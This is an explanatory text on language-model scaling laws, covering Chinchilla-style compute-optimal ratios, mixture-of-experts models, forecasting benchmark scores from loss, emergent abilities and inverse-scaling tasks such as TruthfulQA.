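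Kaplan's batches also contained half a million tokens each, so a small model trained on the best amount of text for its budget took only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Once the researchers tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size, they got an exponent of 0.50. The best size they predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

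Matching learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the exponent in the final row reaches 0.50 without any decay. Decay lowers the loss but doesn't greatly change which size is best, so Hoffmann's explanation for the disagreement seems to be wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with a different analysis. They focused on the embedding parameters, which make up the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. If a network keeps the same proportions as it grows, the size of these tables is proportional to its width, while the size of the rest is proportional to the cube of its width. The embedding parameters are therefore half of the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters, but less than 1% in a model like GPT-3.

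"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" applies the formula fitted to the Chinchilla runs to the range that Kaplan studied, leaving out the embedding parameters. Over that range, the best model size grows as computation (C) raised to a power between 0.74 and 0.78. The paper also reports an experiment with five very small models, in which the best size grew as C^0.49 when all the parameters were counted and as C^0.74 when the embeddings were left out.

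The two accounts differ over how much of the gap the counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the counting, but they were trying to explain Kaplan's adjusted 0.73, and their models had fewer than 5 million parameters. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, reproduced the unadjusted figure, and found that warm-up and optimiser settings also mattered. In both accounts, the errors were worst in the smallest models and shrank as models grew. Kaplan's measurements of small models therefore changed the slope of the whole fitted line, and the error grew the further anyone extended the line.

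Porian and colleagues tuned their optimiser settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the corrected result towards that ratio. They checked their tuning runs for signs of this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

### The replication and its refitted constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, checked the fit because Chinchilla did not match the published formula. The original data were not public, so they reconstructed 240 runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They then fitted the same formula to the reconstructed data.

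The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51, and the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the original fit. The new constants therefore agree with the training-curve method, the equal-compute curves and Chinchilla itself.

Two mistakes distorted the published fit. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a training run of 100 billion tokens.

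The early stopping also explains why the published fit looked so certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size, but the replication team estimated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a more exact extraction from the same chart, which gave an exponent of about 0.50 and a range about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the two ends of that range give ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of nearly two, so long extrapolations remain uncertain.

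The refitted constants change the worked example in the following way. (The calculations use more decimal places than the rounded values above.)

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| Best use of ten times the compute | 69 billion parameters, 7.6 trillion tokens | 173 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |

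Adding text still helps more than adding parameters, but its advantage shrinks by about half, from about 0.09 to 0.04. The best size for ten times GPT-3's compute is almost exactly GPT-3's size. GPT-3 was still too large for the compute OpenAI used to train it. For that amount of compute, the refitted constants give a best size of 53 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.99.

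The refitted constants also change some comparisons between small models and GPT-3. With the published constants, a model with 13 billion parameters has a lower predicted loss than GPT-3 at equal compute (1.96 against 2.00). With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is slightly higher (2.015 against 2.009). A model with 2.7 billion parameters could match GPT-3 with about 50 trillion tokens under the published constants. Under the refitted ones, no amount of data would be enough, because the penalty for its size alone is too great, and the smallest model that could match GPT-3 would have about 6 billion parameters.

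### How the best ratio varies

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the text and on how developers build and train the model, and the formula suggests it could be quite sensitive to both. For example, if better text halved B and nothing else changed, the best model for a given budget would be 2.6 times larger, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall to a seventh of what it was.

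The evidence on whether higher-quality text favours larger models is mixed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it does, with fewer tokens per parameter. On the OpenWebText2 collection, DeepSeek found that the best model size grew as C^0.58, where C is the training compute. Porian and colleagues found C^0.52 on the same collection and suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text, since the collection was small for the compute used.

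Researchers also disagree about whether improved training methods raise the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that their small MiniCPM models did best with many more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla had, which they attributed to advances in model design and training. But Porian and colleagues used most of the same advances and still found best ratios between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter.

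A different kind of training can change the ratio of tokens to parameters more. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage, whereas ordinary language models predict the next token. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports equal-compute curves for diffusion models at nine budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. Extrapolated to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the curves give a best size of 15 billion parameters with 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter, about four times Chinchilla's ratio. Even by this estimate, an existing diffusion model called LLaDA was too small for its budget, with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens.

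When fresh text runs out, the best model size for a given amount of computation increases. Lovelace and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 500 million distinct tokens and a computing budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes through the text. Their own formula, which adds a penalty for repetition, gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, the larger one had a loss of 2.88 and the smaller one 3.02. The model that the Chinchilla formula gave for half the budget, with 390 million parameters and eight passes, had a loss of 2.94, which was also better than that of the 700-million-parameter model.

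Misjudging the ratio slightly raises the loss very little, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

### Counting the cost of use

Because of that flatness, overtraining can be worthwhile. A model somewhat smaller than the compute-optimal size takes little more compute to train and less to run. Porian and colleagues describe work by Sardana and Frankle, who adjusted the scaling law to account for how much a model is expected to be used and found that this favors smaller models.

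The same calculus as before shows why. Training takes 6ND operations, and processing T tokens in use takes another 2NT, so the total is

6ND + 2NT = 6N × (D + T/3).

Three tokens in use therefore cost as much as one token in training. If the developer wants to reach a given loss at the lowest total cost, the condition for the best size becomes

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/(3D)).

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier one. As T grows, the right side grows. To restore the balance, the developer has to train a smaller model on more text, which raises the size penalty and lowers the data penalty.

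On the refitted constants, the best model for GPT-3's compute has 53 billion parameters and is trained on a trillion tokens. If people will use the model to process 10 trillion tokens, training about 23 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens reaches the same loss with the least total compute. That is about 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the compute-optimal ratio. Training takes 42% more compute, but processing each token in use takes less than half as much, so the total falls by about a third.

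The savings have a limit. A model with half of the 53 billion parameters needs about 26% more training compute to reach the same loss, and one with a quarter of them needs 4.5 times as much compute. A model with fewer than about 8 billion parameters can't reach that loss, however much text it is trained on.

Overtraining also requires more text. The model with 23 billion parameters needs about three times as many tokens as the compute-optimal one, and the calculation assumes that none of them are repeated. A developer who has to repeat a small collection many times has a reason to train a larger model with fewer passes instead.

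## Models that use only some of their parameters for each token

Training a larger dense model on a given amount of text always takes more computation. A mixture-of-experts model can store ten times as many parameters as a dense model and still do about the same amount of arithmetic per token. Whether larger mixture-of-experts models stay better therefore depends on whether extra parameters help when each token uses only a few of them.

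### The router and the experts

Each layer of a GPT-style network has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's list of numbers separately. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a small matrix called the router.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. The router multiplies the token's list by its matrix and gets one score per expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. It turns these into weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The weights here are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the two experts with the highest weights process the token, and the layer combines their outputs:

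output = 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x),

where x is the token's list and E₁(x) and E₂(x) are what the two experts make of it. The other two experts do nothing for this token. The next token gets its own scores and may go elsewhere, and each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router.

Training adjusts the router together with the experts. It can change the weight the router gives each chosen expert in small steps, but not the choice itself, because an expert is either chosen or not. Researchers who applied the method to language in 2017 thought a router would have to compare at least two experts per token to learn anything. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) found in *Switch Transformers* that one is enough.

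### Total and active parameters

About a third of the parameters in GPT-3's layers belong to attention and two thirds to the feed-forward networks. The table shows how the total number of parameters and the number used for each token would differ if each feed-forward network became eight experts of the same size. The counts leave out the routers, which would add only about 10 million parameters, and the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers.

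| | GPT-3 | Eight experts, one per token | Eight experts, two per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention parameters | 58 billion | 58 billion | 58 billion |
| Feed-forward parameters | 116 billion | 928 billion | 928 billion |
| Total parameters | 174 billion | 986 billion | 986 billion |
| Active parameters | 174 billion | 174 billion | 290 billion |
| Training compute for 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
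| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 0.35 terabytes | 2 terabytes | 2 terabytes |

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, because experts that aren't chosen for a token do no arithmetic for it. The earlier formula therefore becomes C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked this formula against a detailed count of operations and found the two close for every share of inactive experts they tried. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts.

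Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total, not the 56 billion its name suggests, and uses about 13 billion of them for each token, with two of eight experts active (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). These figures imply that each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and that the parts every token uses have about 1.7 billion.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes recent models that use "fine-grained" experts, which are smaller than the ordinary feed-forward network they replace. A developer can then use several experts per token without raising the number of active parameters.

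### Adding experts without adding computation per token

Fedus and his co-authors at Google started from T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million parameters, and replaced every other feed-forward network with a set of experts. They trained the models to fill in missing words in web text, so the losses aren't comparable with those quoted so far. Every model in the table used about the same computation per token.

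| Experts | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0.22 billion | 1.636 |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

Increasing the total number of parameters by adding experts lowered the loss at every step. Each doubling of the number of experts lowered it by about 0.03 up to 64 experts, the next doubling by 0.012, and the last by 0.005.

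The sparse model needed about ten times as many parameters as a dense model to reach almost the same loss. After 100,000 training steps, the loss was 1.553 for the sparse model, with 7.4 billion parameters, and 1.550 for the dense model, with 739 million. But the dense model used 3.5 times as much computation per token and took about twice as long to reach a given loss.

The team also built two much larger models. Switch-XXL had 395 billion parameters and used as much computation per token as a dense model with 11 billion. After 500,000 steps its loss was 1.008, compared with 1.095 for the dense model. Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, but used only about a seventh as much computation per token as Switch-XXL. Although Switch-C had four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL, its loss was worse, at 1.043.

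Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind tested this more systematically in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). They trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each, with 2 to 512 experts, three kinds of router and up to 200 billion total parameters per model. Adding experts improved models of every size, but larger models gained less. According to the formula they fitted, doubling the number of experts with their best router lowers the loss by roughly 2.5% for a model with 100 million active parameters and by 1.2% for one with 10 billion.

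The same formula gives the size of a dense model that would do equally well. With 128 experts, a model with 5 million active parameters matches a dense model with about 50 million, and one with a billion active parameters matches a dense model with nearly 4 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters, or at about 85 billion with the two weaker routers.

These limits depend heavily on the amount of training text. All the models processed the same number of tokens, so the large ones had far fewer tokens per parameter, and Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more text. According to Abnar and colleagues, a later study, from 2024, attributed the shrinking gains partly to this fixed amount of text and partly to the fixed size of the experts. When the study varied both, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones at every compute budget.

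Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also varied the amount of training text. They trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, using between 1 and 32 experts and sending each token to one of them. They then fitted a loss formula like Hoffmann's, but with constants that change with the number of experts. For a billion active parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.58 for the dense model, 2.51 with eight experts and 2.46 with 32. The 32-expert model would have about 19 billion parameters in total. Each doubling of the number of experts lowers the loss by between 0.020 and 0.027, with no sign of flattening by 32 experts, which agrees with the Switch results up to 64.

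The gain still shrinks as the active part grows, but slowly. At 20 tokens per active parameter, 32 experts lower the loss by 0.12 for a billion active parameters, 0.09 for 10 billion and 0.06 for 100 billion. The last two figures are extrapolations well beyond the models in the experiments. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites work on models with more than 50 billion parameters, in which mixture-of-experts models matched or beat dense ones while using similar or less active computation.

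A newer paper, *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), suggests that the total parameter count matters even more. The total count explained 93% of the variation in performance between models and the active count explained 64%, though these percentages depend on how widely each count varied among the models. In the fitted law, doubling the total lowers the loss by about 3.5% if the number of experts and the share in use stay the same, but the active count also grows in that case.

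### Dividing a fixed training budget

Most developers fix their training compute and can choose everything else. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and left between 0 and 98% of the experts inactive for each token. At every budget, loss fell as the inactive share rose, as long as the total number of parameters could grow. The best total number of parameters increased with the inactive share, while the best number of active parameters decreased. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, also found that the best active share falls as the total grows.

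In Ludziejewski and colleagues' results, the best dense model for 10²² FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has fewer active parameters, 12.2 billion, and trains on more tokens, 137 billion. Its predicted loss is 2.07, compared with 2.16 for the dense model.

If the total is fixed instead, making a model sparser reduces its active parameters, which can make it worse. In the Apple experiments, models with up to about 500 million total parameters did best when dense at most compute budgets. For larger totals, some sparsity helped because the saved computation allowed training on more text. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this directly with three models with 1.1 billion total parameters each and the same training compute. The versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one, although they used 36% and 61%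 less computation per token, respectively.

This advantage depends on having enough fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, so a developer who is short of text has less reason to choose one.

### Recall and reasoning

Extra experts seem to help a model remember facts more than reason. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 65 billion tokens. On factual questions, the mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters, despite having far fewer active parameters. On commonsense and mathematics tests, they did worse than those dense models, and adding experts could not make up for having fewer active parameters.

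The researchers also proved a version of this for networks with a single layer. To memorise n arbitrary examples, a dense network needs at least about n parameters. A mixture-of-experts network needs a similar total number, but only about √(n × m) active parameters, where m is the length of the lists passing through it. Each expert can memorise its own share of the examples.

In the proof's reasoning problem, the model must decide whether any point in a network connects directly to both a given start and a given end. The attention part has to pack the relevant connections into one list before passing them to any expert. If the list is too short, it loses information that no number of experts can recover. A dense model with the same total number of parameters can use longer lists.

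Results from trained models are less consistent. Switch-Base, with 7.4 billion parameters, beat the dense T5-Base by 6.2 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and by 6.7 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but did 2.7 points worse on the harder questions in ARC, a set of school science questions. Switch-XXL beat its dense counterpart on three tests of factual knowledge but scored 87.5 against 89.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text, so its lower score may not be due to its design.

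Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did about as well as denser ones on commonsense and factual tests but worse on reading comprehension. They suspected that the sparser models do too little computation per token for such tasks. In support of this, mixture-of-experts models gained more than dense models of similar active size when they could write out intermediate steps before answering.

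Much of the disagreement comes from which dense models are used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models usually do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, even on some reasoning tests, but they do worse on reasoning than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

### Memory, communication and uneven use

The eight-expert GPT-3 would need 2 terabytes just to store its parameters. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four such servers, while GPT-3 itself would fit on one. The best number of experts therefore depends on how much memory is available. For a training budget of 10²³ FLOP, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that a dense model is best if it has to fit into 24 gigabytes, eight experts are best for 80 gigabytes, and 32 or more are best for 640 gigabytes.

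Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, so each token's list has to travel to the chip that holds its expert and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. In one test by Fedus and colleagues, the dense T5-Base processed 1,600 passages a second and a sparse version processed 1,000 on the same hardware, although both nominally did the same amount of computation per token. A sparse version with 64 experts still reached the dense model's loss in a seventh of the training time.

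Routers can also send too many tokens to one expert while others sit idle. In the Switch design, each expert has room for an equal share of the tokens plus a margin. With 1,024 tokens, four experts and a margin of 25%, each expert can take 320. If the router sends 400 tokens to one expert, 80 of them skip the layer and go on unchanged. To prevent this, the team added a small penalty to the training loss that is lowest when all experts get equal use. With the penalty, typically fewer than 1% of tokens skipped a layer. Switch-XXL was still sometimes unstable, and the researchers did not train it for the full million steps they had given T5.

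When a model is in use, the number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, but the operator still has to keep the whole model in memory. With many users at once, different tokens use different experts, so most of the model is in use at any moment. One way to reduce the memory needed is to train a small dense model to imitate the large sparse one. Fedus and colleagues trained a dense 223-million-parameter model to imitate its 3.8-billion-parameter sparse counterpart, but the small model kept only about 30% of the larger model's improvement.

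### Which parameter count a forecast means

Clark and colleagues wrote that routing "bifurcates the definition of size", because a model's total parameter count differs from the number it uses for each token. If GPT-4 had been built like the eight-expert GPT-3, forecasts of 200 billion and a trillion parameters could both have been right, depending on which of these they counted. The distinction matters because later reports described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model.

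Estimating the active and total parameter counts also requires different evidence. A training budget limits the active count multiplied by the number of tokens, but it provides little evidence about the total. The memory and communication speed of the available hardware limit the total. Converting an estimate of OpenAI's spending into parameters therefore gives an active count, and the total could be several times larger or, as in Switch-C, hundreds of times larger.

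Neither count shows how capable the model would be. An alternative is to estimate how large a dense model would have to be to reach the same loss, but the estimate depends on the formula. For the eight-expert GPT-3, Clark's formula gives about 200 billion parameters and Ludziejewski's gives about 430 billion. Both estimates are extrapolated from much smaller models.

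## Whether lower loss means better results on every task

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people want models to answer questions and carry out tasks. Calling larger models better can mean that they have lower loss, score higher on average across many tests, or do better on every test and every question. Larger models have lower loss if all the models train on the same text and have plenty of it. They also tend to score higher on average, and forecasters have predicted such averages fairly well. But they don't do better on every task, even when trained on the same text as smaller ones.

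A model can get much better or worse at a particular task with little change in its overall loss, which is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the typical probability it gives to the right answer rises from about 14% to 37%, but its overall loss falls by only 0.001. If the model instead got worse at sums by the same amount, a slight improvement on other text would offset the rise in overall loss.

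### Average scores

Brown and colleagues gave all eight GPT-3 models the same benchmark tests. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden sorted the results into 11 categories and rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible score, which he sometimes had to guess. He then plotted the scores against each model's loss rather than its size, because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a trend based on size would have underestimated what larger models could gain from efficient training.

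In most categories, scores rose at a similar and fairly steady rate as loss fell, and GPT-3 did about as well as expected from the smaller models. But on arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores didn't improve at first and then rose rapidly. On ANLI, a reading test whose writers had looked for questions that fooled a language model, only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to make progress.

The shape of the average depended on how Finnveden weighted the tests. Arithmetic had 10 benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category. When every benchmark counted equally, the average rose much faster at the largest sizes, but most of this acceleration disappeared when every category counted equally.

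Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with S-curves, which flatten as scores approach the maximum. He concluded that reaching near-perfect scores would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute. His method assumed that two models with the same loss would do equally well on tasks, even if one was a small model trained on a lot of text and the other was a large model trained on little.

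Finnveden first checked the forecast in 2022, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. PaLM was a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. Its average score fell on the trend he had fitted to the GPT-3 models. It did better than predicted on the SuperGLUE language tests and worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to. He considered the match weak evidence, because the average used an arbitrary weighting and he had inferred PaLM's loss from its size and training text. Google also claimed to have improved its training methods, so a score merely on trend could be a slight disappointment.

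In 2023 he switched to the Chinchilla formula and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 fitted the trend about as well as PaLM had, although its position on the graph depended on leaked figures. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he used. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on a pronoun test and a test of reading and arithmetic, and as predicted on a test of common sense. Its average matched the trend, but four tests are a weak check, and models already scored close to the maximum on some of them.

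Epoch AI tested this kind of forecast more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The researchers collected results on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, for 36 models from 11 families, covering five orders of magnitude of training compute. They estimated each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, fitted an S-curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the stronger ones. When they predicted overall scores across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points.

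Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some. The method also needed models that had already made some progress on the task. If every known model still scores at chance level, the curve is little help in predicting when scores will start to rise.

A model's results on other benchmarks predict its score on a given benchmark better than its training compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several predictors on 38 models and six benchmarks. The most accurate was a single number summarising the model's results on the other benchmarks, which had a typical error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for training compute. This supports the idea that models have a general level of ability that shows up across many tests.

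To forecast the best models of a later period, the team also had to predict that general level. Predicting it from release date gave an error of about 8 points, while predicting it from compute gave about 11. Release date also reflects improvements in training methods, so some of the apparent benefit of size in a series of released models comes from those improvements.

### How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

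In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, forecasters could not have used a smooth fall in loss to predict what GPT-4 would be able to do.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes their argument that scores counting only exact answers can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

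For example, suppose a task has a ten-token answer and a model passes only if it gets every token right. The chance of that is the product of the ten tokens' probabilities, or

e^(−10 × loss),

where the loss is the average over those ten tokens. The table shows what happens if each tenfold increase in size halves this loss. The sizes and losses are invented.

| Parameters | Loss on the answer's tokens | Typical probability of each correct token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
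|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss follows a smooth power law throughout. But on a test of 100 such questions, the two smallest models together would get about two right, and the next larger model would get 14. Someone who looked only at pass rates might conclude that the ability appears between 10 and 100 billion parameters.

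Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. A model usually gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one, and raising it further to 99% adds nothing to the score. The total score still rises gradually if models start to get different questions right at different sizes, but it can jump if the questions are all alike and models start to get them right at the same size.

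For tasks like these, Schaeffer's argument undermines the claim that jumps are unpredictable, because a forecaster who measures token probabilities can see improvement before the model gets any answer fully right. But the jump still matters in practice, since a model that gets a calculation right 2% of the time is of little use to anyone who needs the answer, even if its token probabilities have improved smoothly.

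Better measures don't remove every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points sometimes fall into two groups, one that has an ability and one that mostly lacks it. A greater share of runs may succeed as models grow, so the average over many runs rises gradually even though each run shows a jump. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they can't average over runs and may see a sudden change.

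### Predicting one task from loss

A task's score would be easiest to predict if it fell on a straight line when plotted against loss, perhaps after a mathematical transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit to such a line only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

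Lower loss may still help on the other 61% of tasks, because results can depart from a straight line and still improve every time loss falls. But these departures are a serious problem for forecasters, who have to choose a curve before they know how larger models will perform.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) answers Lourie's result by citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or how they split text into tokens. This supports Finnveden's assumption for models trained on the same data, but not for comparing GPT-3 with PaLM, which had different data. There may be exceptions even with the same data, since Abnar and colleagues found that sparser mixture-of-experts models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with equal loss.

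The two findings are compatible. A given loss can correspond to a consistent level of ability even when the relation between them isn't a straight line, and changing the training text can shift that relation. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore measure the relation on small models and use it to predict the ability of larger ones, but can't be sure it will hold at losses no model has yet reached.

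### Questions that reward imitation of human mistakes

Performance on some tasks gets worse as loss falls, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Text contains false beliefs, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters was that a mirror is a piece of glass and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the answer from the model with 175 billion parameters was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

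The largest GPT-3 did best when given an instruction that encouraged it to be truthful, with 58% of its answers truthful, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, a family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, so the trend within that family isn't due to different amounts of training text.

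The scoring favoured models that said little, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. On that version, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

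The choice of questions could also have made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it was. The researchers tested their first questions on it and threw away those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. However, larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful, even though the researchers hadn't filtered the questions against them. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. On these changed questions, larger models did better in every family, so odd wording is unlikely to explain most of the result.

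### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, with cash prizes, to find more such tasks. The contest attracted 99 submissions, of which 11 won a prize. Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's models, and the organisers checked the results on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just because it exploited a quirk of GPT-3. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

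The organisers offered larger prizes for tasks where failure would clearly matter in the real world, but awarded none of them. Entrants were looking for tasks on which larger models fail, so the contest shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

In several tasks, models seemed to repeat familiar text instead of following the instructions. In Memo Trap, for instance, a model had to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Other tasks contained an easier task that a model could mistake for the real one, or gave correct examples that happened to suggest a wrong rule. In Modus Tollens, the organisers thought that larger models had learned a logical mistake that people often make.

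Models larger than those in the contest didn't always do worse on these tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results for five tasks, and OpenAI published GPT-4's result for a sixth.

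| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM as size grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without correcting it | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a new ending | Falls, then rises | Worse than guessing |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | Not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Copy text without obeying a command in it | Falls | Not reported |
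| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Falls, then rises | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant digits | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds useful information | Falls | Good |
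| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a misleading example | Rises | Nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One question in NeQA asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't handle the format and guesses, so it is right about half the time. A larger one connects "beagle" with "dog", ignores the "not" and does worse than guessing. A still larger one may take account of the "not" and choose "pigeon". The researchers didn't test this hypothesis directly.

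The recovery was often incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM still did worse than small PaLM models on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, although Wei's team counted all three as having recovered. The PaLM models also didn't get equal amounts of training. The smallest, with a billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as the largest, so the curve shows the combined effect of more parameters and more text.

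McKenzie and colleagues likewise used "larger" to mean more training compute, whether it came from parameters or text. They also tested Anthropic models of fixed size throughout training, and on some tasks the models got worse as they processed more text. So inverse scaling isn't only an effect of having more parameters.

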